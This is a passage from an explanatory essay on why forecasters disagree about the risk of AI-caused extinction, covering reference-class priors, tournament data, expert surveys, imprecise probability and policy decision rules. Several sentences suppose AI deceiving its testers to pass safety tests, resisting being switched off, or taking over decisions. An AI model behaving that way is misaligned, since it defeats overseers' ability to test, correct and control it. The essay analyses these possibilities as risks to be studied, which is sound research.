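The last row overstates the agreement about extinction, though. It includes outcomes on which the groups already agreed, such as a large fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI. The sceptics put that at 4% by 2100, higher than the concerned group's 2%. For AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the median was 0.02% among the sceptics and 12% in the concerned group.

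Sceptics expected slow change partly by default, but they also gave reasons specific to AI. They argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need humans, as had happened with self-driving cars, that robots would lag behind software, and that companies might not deploy powerful AI widely because of its cost. Someone with no prior view about the speed of change could reach a late date from these arguments alone.

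Participants also differed, less obviously, on which outcome needs explaining. Sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while a concerned participant said that many would have to go right for it to survive. If an outcome requires six independent steps and each has a 60% chance, its probability is about 5%. The risk of extinction is therefore about 5% if extinction is the outcome that requires the six steps, and about 95% if survival is. The number of steps and their probabilities are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from which outcome a person treats as the default.

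The organisers concluded that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out this argument about survival, which concerns the starting prior rather than AI.

### Could the choice of class produce the whole gap?

Freitas-Groff's reference classes gave a risk of extinction between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. That 2,000-fold range in odds is nearly ten times the 208-fold gap between the groups. A sceptic who started from other extinction threats, at 0.005%, and a concerned participant who started from the species class, at 6.7%, would be about 1,400-fold apart before either considered any evidence about AI. To end up only 208-fold apart, they would have to read the evidence in ways that brought them closer together.

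So different defaults could account for the entire gap, but the same forecasts could also come from a shared default of 1%. The comparison is also loose, because Freitas-Groff's figures assume that superhuman AI has arrived and cover only extinction, whereas the groups forecast a slightly broader outcome by 2100 and had to allow for superhuman AI not arriving. The most sceptical participant's final forecast was one in a million, a hundred times below the bottom of Freitas-Groff's range, so that person must have used a default outside the range or found strong evidence against a catastrophe.

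The 2022 tournament offers some indirect evidence that general defaults matter. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of biological and nuclear risk. Evidence about AI can't explain their higher estimates for the other two risks. A general sense of how fragile civilisation is could explain all three, but so could a habit of picking larger numbers.

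*The Extinction Tournament* also reports that the experts and superforecasters largely agreed where good data existed but disagreed about events that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. This is consistent with the two groups having different defaults, which should matter most where data is scarce. But if a difference in general defaults were the only cause, the experts' estimates should have exceeded the superforecasters' by about the same factor for each unprecedented risk. The gap was much larger for AI, which suggests that something specific to AI also contributed.

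### What happens when everyone assumes AGI

A survey after the 2022 tournament provides a partial test. Participants forecast extinction again, assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070 or that the world economy had grown by more than 15% in a year by then. Hadshar reports the medians for the 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 experts who answered.

| Assumption | Extinction by | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio of odds |
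|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (extinction from AI only) | 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9.0 |
| AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 6% | 6.3 |
| AGI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 7% | 2.4 |
| Very rapid growth by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 3% | 3.1 |
| Very rapid growth by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

Assuming that AGI would arrive in time removed only about a sixth of the gap between the groups, measured in log odds, which suggests that they did not disagree mainly about its arrival. Moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 then removed about half of the remaining gap. As in the adversarial collaboration, the superforecasters seem to have expected much of the danger to come later.

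The later survey changed the question as well as the assumption. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, but the later survey asked for "the probability of human extinction", without naming a cause. In the tournament, the median forecasts of extinction from any cause by 2100 were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts of all kinds, the same as the later medians given AGI. Some participants may have repeated their estimate for all causes. The increase from 0.225% to 1% may therefore have little to do with AGI.

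Better question wording would not have separated defaults from evidence. Asking forecasters to assume AGI removes disagreement about when it arrives, but each forecast still combines a default with the forecaster's beliefs about how AGI would behave. A superforecaster who answers 1% may have started from a low base rate, or may have started higher and been reassured by progress in AI safety.

### Familiarity with the arguments

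*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, gives some support to the idea that sceptics may simply not know the case for AI risk. Field asked the experts how well they knew terms from AI safety and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

The respondents fell into two clusters. Those in the first saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always switch it off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Those in the second saw AI as an agent that people may not be able to control, and expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself.

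People in the tool camp knew less about AI safety. For example, 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the term well or fairly well.

But the link with concern about catastrophe was weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that view. Some of the correlation probably came from the safety researchers, about a tenth of the sample, who know the terms because of their job and chose the job partly because they were worried. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

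Field also had each participant read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Views shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that the passages had an effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether learning the arguments changes people's views. The adversarial collaboration was a stronger test, because its sceptics studied the arguments for a median of 80 hours, and their median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain why some AI researchers are unconcerned, but it explains little of the 208-fold gap.

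Field describes the agent camp as comparing future AI to a species and the tool camp as comparing it to other software. Each comparison is a reference class, but it comes with claims about how AI will behave, such as whether it will resist being switched off. We can't tell from someone's camp whether they started with the comparison or the claims. Field measured agreement on a five-point scale, not probabilities, so we also can't calculate how much of a difference in probability comes from each.

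### Different ideas of cause and effect

*Why They Disagree* (2025) examines the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, using several language models to break them into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. It found little disagreement about moral values. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly over causes, especially over how far a complex system's behaviour follows from its design or emerges without anyone intending it.

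Such a premise affects how people read evidence, and modest differences in interpretation can add up. Suppose an AI system deceives its testers. Someone who thinks behaviour follows from design may see a fault that engineers will fix and assign a likelihood ratio near 1, while someone who expects unplanned behaviour to emerge may see a sign of worse to come and assign a ratio of 3. After five observations like this, their odds would differ by a factor of about 243 even if their defaults were identical, which is more than the whole gap in the adversarial collaboration. The true effect would be smaller because real observations overlap.

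*Why They Disagree* reports that the two sides disagreed about jobs because they disagreed about whether theories drawn from past technologies still apply, which is close to a dispute about reference classes. However, the study covers only what guests chose to say in public, and it notes that this may not match the private reasoning behind their opinions.

### Trust in long arguments

The concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. Field borrows a similar distinction from Jacob Steinhardt, between an engineering approach that extrapolates from existing AI systems and a philosophical approach that uses thought experiments about much more advanced ones.

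One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the difference might come from the debate itself. Nobody has built AGI or a technology that could kill everyone, so a sceptic can appeal to history, while a concerned person has to explain why the future will be different. Another accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them. A third pointed out that nobody knows whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on other subjects or only on AI.

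Distrust of long arguments can't easily explain the gap on its own. Suppose someone would put the risk at 25% if they accepted the argument for AI risk and at 0.1% if they rejected it. If they think the argument has an 80% chance of being sound, they should estimate about 20%, which matches the concerned group. If they give it even a 1% chance, they should estimate 0.35%. To stay at 0.12%, the sceptics would have to give it less than a one in a thousand chance. General doubts about long arguments don't justify so much confidence that this one is unsound. The sceptics more likely thought that even a sound argument would imply a risk well below 25%, for example because killing everyone is difficult.

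### Selection and social influence

Each group's most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning alignment researchers for the concerned group and superforecasters for the sceptics. If the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament came to put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more, the median sceptic would raise their own estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

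Such deference may be sensible. Rosenberg and colleagues think that if trusted peers changed their minds, participants would more likely take this as a sign of surprising new information than simply conform. But if people choose whom to trust partly based on agreement, each group's confidence will come partly from hearing its own opinions repeated.

A theorem by Robert Aumann doesn't settle whether the remaining disagreement comes from defaults. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains it, rational people with the same prior can't go on disagreeing once their final probabilities, and their rationality, are common knowledge. The two groups knew each other's views and still disagreed, so if they were all perfectly rational and regarded each other as such, their priors must have differed. But the participants did not fully trust each other's judgement,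 so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and they could have disagreed even with the same prior.

The lack of agreement after eight weeks isn't unusual enough to need a special explanation. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theories but often gained a more nuanced understanding of the problem.

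### Where the default ends and the evidence begins

Even a study that asked everyone for a default and a set of likelihood ratios would have to define what belongs in each. People often choose a reference class for AI because of an argument about how AI will behave, and they could count that argument as part of the default or as evidence.

Suppose Nadia gives 10% of the weight to the species class, with a risk of 6.7%, and 90% to other extinction threats, with a risk of 0.005%, for an average of 0.67%. She then hears an argument that advanced AI will pursue goals of its own. She thinks the argument is nine times as likely to be convincing if the species class is the right guide as if the other class is. This makes her two weights equal and raises her forecast to 3.4%. Omar starts with the same weights but finds the argument worthless, so he stays at 0.67%.

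Nadia's and Omar's odds now differ by a factor of about five. Whether we attribute that gap to defaults or to evidence depends on how we define "default", though their beliefs are the same under either definition. If the default is what each believed before hearing the argument, they had the same default and the whole gap comes from evidence. If it is the average of the classes after each has chosen weights, Nadia's default is 3.4% and Omar's is 0.67%, and the whole gap comes from defaults.

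It is unclear whether the concerned group's starting point is a default or a conclusion from evidence. Comparing AI to a more intelligent species already assumes that intelligence gives AI power over people and that AI may use that power against their interests. Sceptics who start from slow change likewise assume that AI will spread through the economy much as other technologies have. If either group were asked for a prior "before the evidence", its answer would probably already reflect some of that evidence.

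Researchers could reduce the ambiguity by deciding in advance which facts belong to the default. They could first ask people new to the subject how likely humans would be to die out within fifty years of the arrival of something more capable than humans, without saying that it was software or that people had built it. They could then reveal those facts, followed by the main arguments on each side, and record the forecast after each step. The order of the facts would affect how much of the gap each one appeared to explain, so it would need to vary between participants. Any disagreement over the first question would be about defaults, as everyone had agreed to define them beforehand.

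## Reporting a range instead of a single prior

When people can't agree on a default prior, a forecaster can report a range instead of a single number. Some critics go further and think governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk from AI.

### The case against using any number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: counting outcomes in a reference class, deducing the probability from a reliable model, and pointing to the forecaster's record of accurate judgement.

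They think all three fail for AI. In their view, animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents are no evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Models work for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics.

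A good forecasting record doesn't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about 100 million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but object to governments using the forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions, because they think a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

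The claim that we can learn nothing from the reference classes goes too far. The megafauna record is some evidence about what a far more capable newcomer does to those already there, though it can't show whether anyone will build superintelligent AI.

### Uncertainty in both directions

In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, or in their claim that it would probably make extinction more likely. Englander thought governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk is high.

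Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That argument is about what governments may do, and is no reason to believe the risk is low.

Scott Alexander similarly argued in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that uncertainty about AI is no reason to assume the risk is low. He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI and that society should go ahead with it. Alexander compared this to a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but that would be no reason to relax. He added that the base rate is near 0% if the reference class is a hundred harmless inventions, but near 100% if it is the dozen or so cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor.

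Alexander's own rule is that someone totally uncertain about a claim should give it 50%. The rule fails when there are more than two possibilities. For example, it would give 50% each to extinction, disempowerment without extinction, and neither, which adds up to 150%.

### A set of priors

Imprecise probability lets a forecaster hold a set of priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has one precise prior and updates it by Bayes' theorem, and the committee's answer to a question is the range of its members' answers.

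Suppose a forecaster thinks the species class, with an extinction risk of 6.7%, deserves between 5% and 50% of the weight, and gives the rest to other extinction threats, with a risk of 0.005%. The forecaster's prior then ranges from 0.34% to 3.4%.

A range can also distinguish ignorance from balanced evidence. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for blue makes both choices best, because the first implies that blue is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. Both choices make sense for someone who gives blue a range of probabilities from zero to two-thirds and prefers bets with known odds.

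### Walley's model for events that have never happened

The statistician Peter Walley thought that probabilities should be imprecise when evidence is scarce. In 1996 he proposed the imprecise Dirichlet model, which *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) sets out in general form.

Laplace's and Jeffreys's rules both start from a fixed number of imaginary past extinctions. Walley's model fixes only the number of imaginary trials, s. The share of them that ended in extinction, t, can be anything from 0 to 1. After n real inventions and no extinctions, each prior in the set gives:

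probability that the next invention causes extinction = s × t / (n + s)

Setting t to 0 and then to 1 gives the two ends of the range:

lower end = 0, upper end = s / (n + s)

With s = 2 and n = 100, the range is from 0 to 2/102 (about 2%). Laplace's rule is the case where s = 2 and t = 0.5, so its estimate of 0.98% is the midpoint of this range. The table shows how the upper end depends on s.

| Imaginary trials (s) | After 10 inventions | After 100 | After 1,000 |
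|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.99% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 2.0% | 0.20% |
| 10 | 50% | 9.1% | 0.99% |

Walley suggested setting s to at most 2, according to *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022). But *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which applies the model to engineering failures, concludes that with s = 2 the model learns too fast when a type of failure has never occurred. A forecaster who uses the model to report a range instead of a single prior still has to choose s.

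The lower end stays at zero because the set includes a prior under which no invention can cause extinction. A forecaster who finds that too extreme can narrow the range of t. If t lies between 1% and 50%, the probability after 100 harmless inventions ranges from 0.02% to 0.98%.

Even the full range covers only uncertainty about the rate for inventions. Allowing for the possibility that AI is unlike other inventions requires a set of priors covering several reference classes.

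### Choosing a policy

Suppose the risk of AI catastrophe is 0.01% according to one reference class and 5% according to another. A catastrophe would destroy 1,000 units of value. Building AI now gains 20 units, and building it with safeguards gains 15 and halves the risk. Halting gains nothing and carries no risk.

| Policy | Expected value if the risk is 0.01% | Expected value if the risk is 5% |
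|---|---|---|
| Build now | 19.9 | −30 |
| Build with safeguards | 14.95 | −10 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 |

The first class recommends building now and the second recommends halting. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, defines several rules for such cases, three of which give different answers here:

- The worst-case rule (Γ-maximin) chooses the policy whose lowest expected value is highest, which is halting.
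- E-admissibility permits any policy that is best under at least one prior, which allows building now or halting.
- Maximality rules out a policy only if some single alternative beats it under every prior. This allows all three, since safeguards beat building now at 5% and beat halting at 0.01%.

If the set also includes every risk between 0.01% and 5%, E-admissibility permits safeguards too, because they are the best policy when the risk is between 1% and 3%.

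The worst-case rule ignores how plausible each prior is, so anyone could control the decision by adding a high-risk class to the set, even one that deserves almost no weight. A linear average with 10% of the weight on the 5% class gives a risk of 0.51%, and at that risk building now is best. The two more permissive rules don't have this problem, but they leave officials to choose between opposite policies on other grounds.

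A better policy can make the choice easier. If the safeguards cut the risk by 90% instead of 50%, their expected value would be about 15 under one reference class and 10 under the other. The worst-case rule would then select the safeguards, and none of the three rules would select halting.

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor look for policies that should help whatever AI turns out to be like, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Other measures help on one view and do harm on the other. For example, releasing powerful models openly could strengthen society's defences if AI is an ordinary technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

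For now, they advise governments to pursue such openness cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice makes sense only if the danger from superintelligence is fairly low, so it relies on an unstated rough probability. They again favour resilience over emergency restrictions in their 2026 Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*.

### Ranges that don't narrow

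Some sets of priors are so wide that evidence doesn't narrow them. Suppose a forecaster allows the weight on the species class to be anything from 0% to 100%, then sees evidence that favours the class by three to one. Weights of 0% and 100% don't change, and the updated weights in between still fill the whole range. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley accepted it as the result of claiming complete ignorance, but thought that priors expressing slightly less than complete ignorance could still lead to reasonable conclusions.

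With starting weights of 5% to 50%, the same evidence widens the range to between 14% and 75%. Evidence that favours the class by 100 to one instead narrows it to between 84% and 99%. So a range can widen before it narrows, and narrowing it may take strong evidence.

Dilation is stranger, because the range widens whatever the evidence turns out to be. The philosopher Roger White imagines a claim you know nothing about, so your probability for it runs from 0% to 100%. Someone who knows whether it is true writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side and covering the original markings. Before the toss, your probability for heads is 50%. The coin then lands with the claim face up, which means it landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Your probability for heads now also runs from 0% to 100%, and it would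 have widened in the same way if the negation had landed face up.

Defenders reply that each committee member has reacted sensibly. A member who gives the claim 90% moves to 90% for heads if the "true" version shows and to 10% if the "false" version does. The two figures average to 50%, as they should. The toss is irrelevant only to a member who gives the claim exactly 50%.

A safety test could have the same effect. If a forecaster has no idea whether passing means that an AI is safe or that it has learned to deceive its testers, either result could widen their range. The wider range seems to reflect fairly how little they have learned from the test, but it doesn't give them a good reason to pay for one.

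### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argued that a rational person must have precise probabilities, because imprecise ones permit bad sequences of choices. Suppose someone offers you two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

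If your probability of rain runs from 10% to 80%, the expected value of bet A runs from −$5 to $12.50 and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. If you judge the bets separately, E-admissibility permits you to take or refuse each one, and the worst-case rule rejects both. You could therefore turn down the certain $5 you would get by taking both. Someone with a single probability of rain would take bet A if that probability was below 60% and bet B if it was above 40%, so they would always take at least one.

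Elga considers several repairs. You could bet as though the probability were 45%, the midpoint of the range, but then you would have little reason to object to adopting 45% as your probability. You could instead follow a rule of taking bet B whenever you have refused bet A. Elga objects that if you care only about money, bet B offers the same gains and losses whether or not anyone offered you bet A.

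Chandler replies that Elga's reasoning evaluates each bet in isolation. Someone who knows that bet B is coming should consider it when deciding on bet A. Under the worst-case rule, a person who has taken bet A will also take bet B, because a certain $5 is better than risking a loss, but a person who has refused bet A will refuse bet B and end up with nothing. Someone who looks ahead should therefore take both.

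According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga later acknowledged in an erratum that at least one rule for imprecise probabilities forbids refusing both bets. Some philosophers object that this rule gives counterintuitive results in other problems, and defend rules that merely permit refusing both.

The example is still a useful warning for governments. If one measure is beneficial only when AI risk is high and another only when it is low, officials who judge each separately may reject both, even if adopting both would be worthwhile in either case.

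Ranges are also harder to score than single probabilities. Researchers have proved that no numerical scoring rule for imprecise probabilities can be strictly proper, so no such rule ensures that forecasters always do best by reporting exactly what they believe. This matters less for extinction, because no one would be alive to score the forecast if it happened.

### Publishing the result for each class

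A forecaster can publish several results without adopting imprecise probability as a theory of belief. The table shows several results for Freitas-Groff's arithmetic means, which estimate the risk of human extinction in the first fifty years after superhuman AI arrives. In the right column, the named class gets half the weight and the other four share the rest equally.

| Class | Risk if it is the only guide | Risk if it gets half the weight |
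|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| Past technologies | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Product defects | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Existing AI | 0.07% | 1.6% |
| Other extinction threats | 0.005% | 1.6% |

The highest figure in the middle column is more than 1,000 times the lowest. In the right column it is only about 2.5 times the lowest, because the high-risk classes dominate every average.

Publishing the weights lets readers substitute their own and partly meets Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that forecasters explain their numbers. It doesn't make the rates within each class more reliable.

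### Testing a policy against several probabilities

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) use nine scenarios, with probabilities of AI catastrophe from 0.01% to 95%, to represent the range of published opinion rather than choosing a single probability. They define catastrophe as human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Each scenario combines the chances that AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work, that it takes over major decisions, that its goals conflict with human welfare, and that it can't be corrected if its goals go wrong later.

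Very different assumptions can lead to the same total. Giving each of the four steps a 50% chance produces a 19% risk, and assuming that such AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30% chance of taking over produces roughly the same figure. The two scenarios have different economic consequences, because the first leaves a 50% chance that such AI never arrives and growth gets no large boost. The economists chose the component probabilities themselves, as illustrations, to match totals that other people had given.

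Growiec and Prettner then calculate the highest risk that a planner acting for humanity should accept. In one version, AI takes over and either causes extinction at once or makes the economy grow by 30% a year, compared with 1.75% without a takeover. The planner discounts the future at 3% a year. This limit depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

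| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(One passage in the paper gives 0.0028% instead of 0.28%, but the paper's table and summary support the higher figure.)

Growiec and Prettner consider a risk aversion of 1.5 realistic. At that level, the planner should reject the gamble in all nine scenarios, because even the most optimistic gives a 1% chance that an AI that takes over will have harmful goals, so agreeing on the probability of catastrophe wouldn't change the decision. At a risk aversion of 1, the 45% limit falls within the range of the scenarios, so the choice of probability can change the decision. Disagreement about risk aversion can therefore matter more than disagreement about reference classes.

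Growiec and Prettner also ask what the planner would pay to remove the risk if nobody could stop AI development. With a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 25% of consumption every year to remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of a fatal failure fifty years later. If both chances were 10%, the planner would give up 94%. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety even if the optimists are right.

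Those percentages apply to an economy growing by 30% a year forever. After about ten years, people in that economy could give up 94% of their consumption and still be richer than when they started, so the figures are a poor guide to what a government should spend today. The calculation also assumes the money would remove the risk completely, and nobody knows whether any amount of spending could do that.
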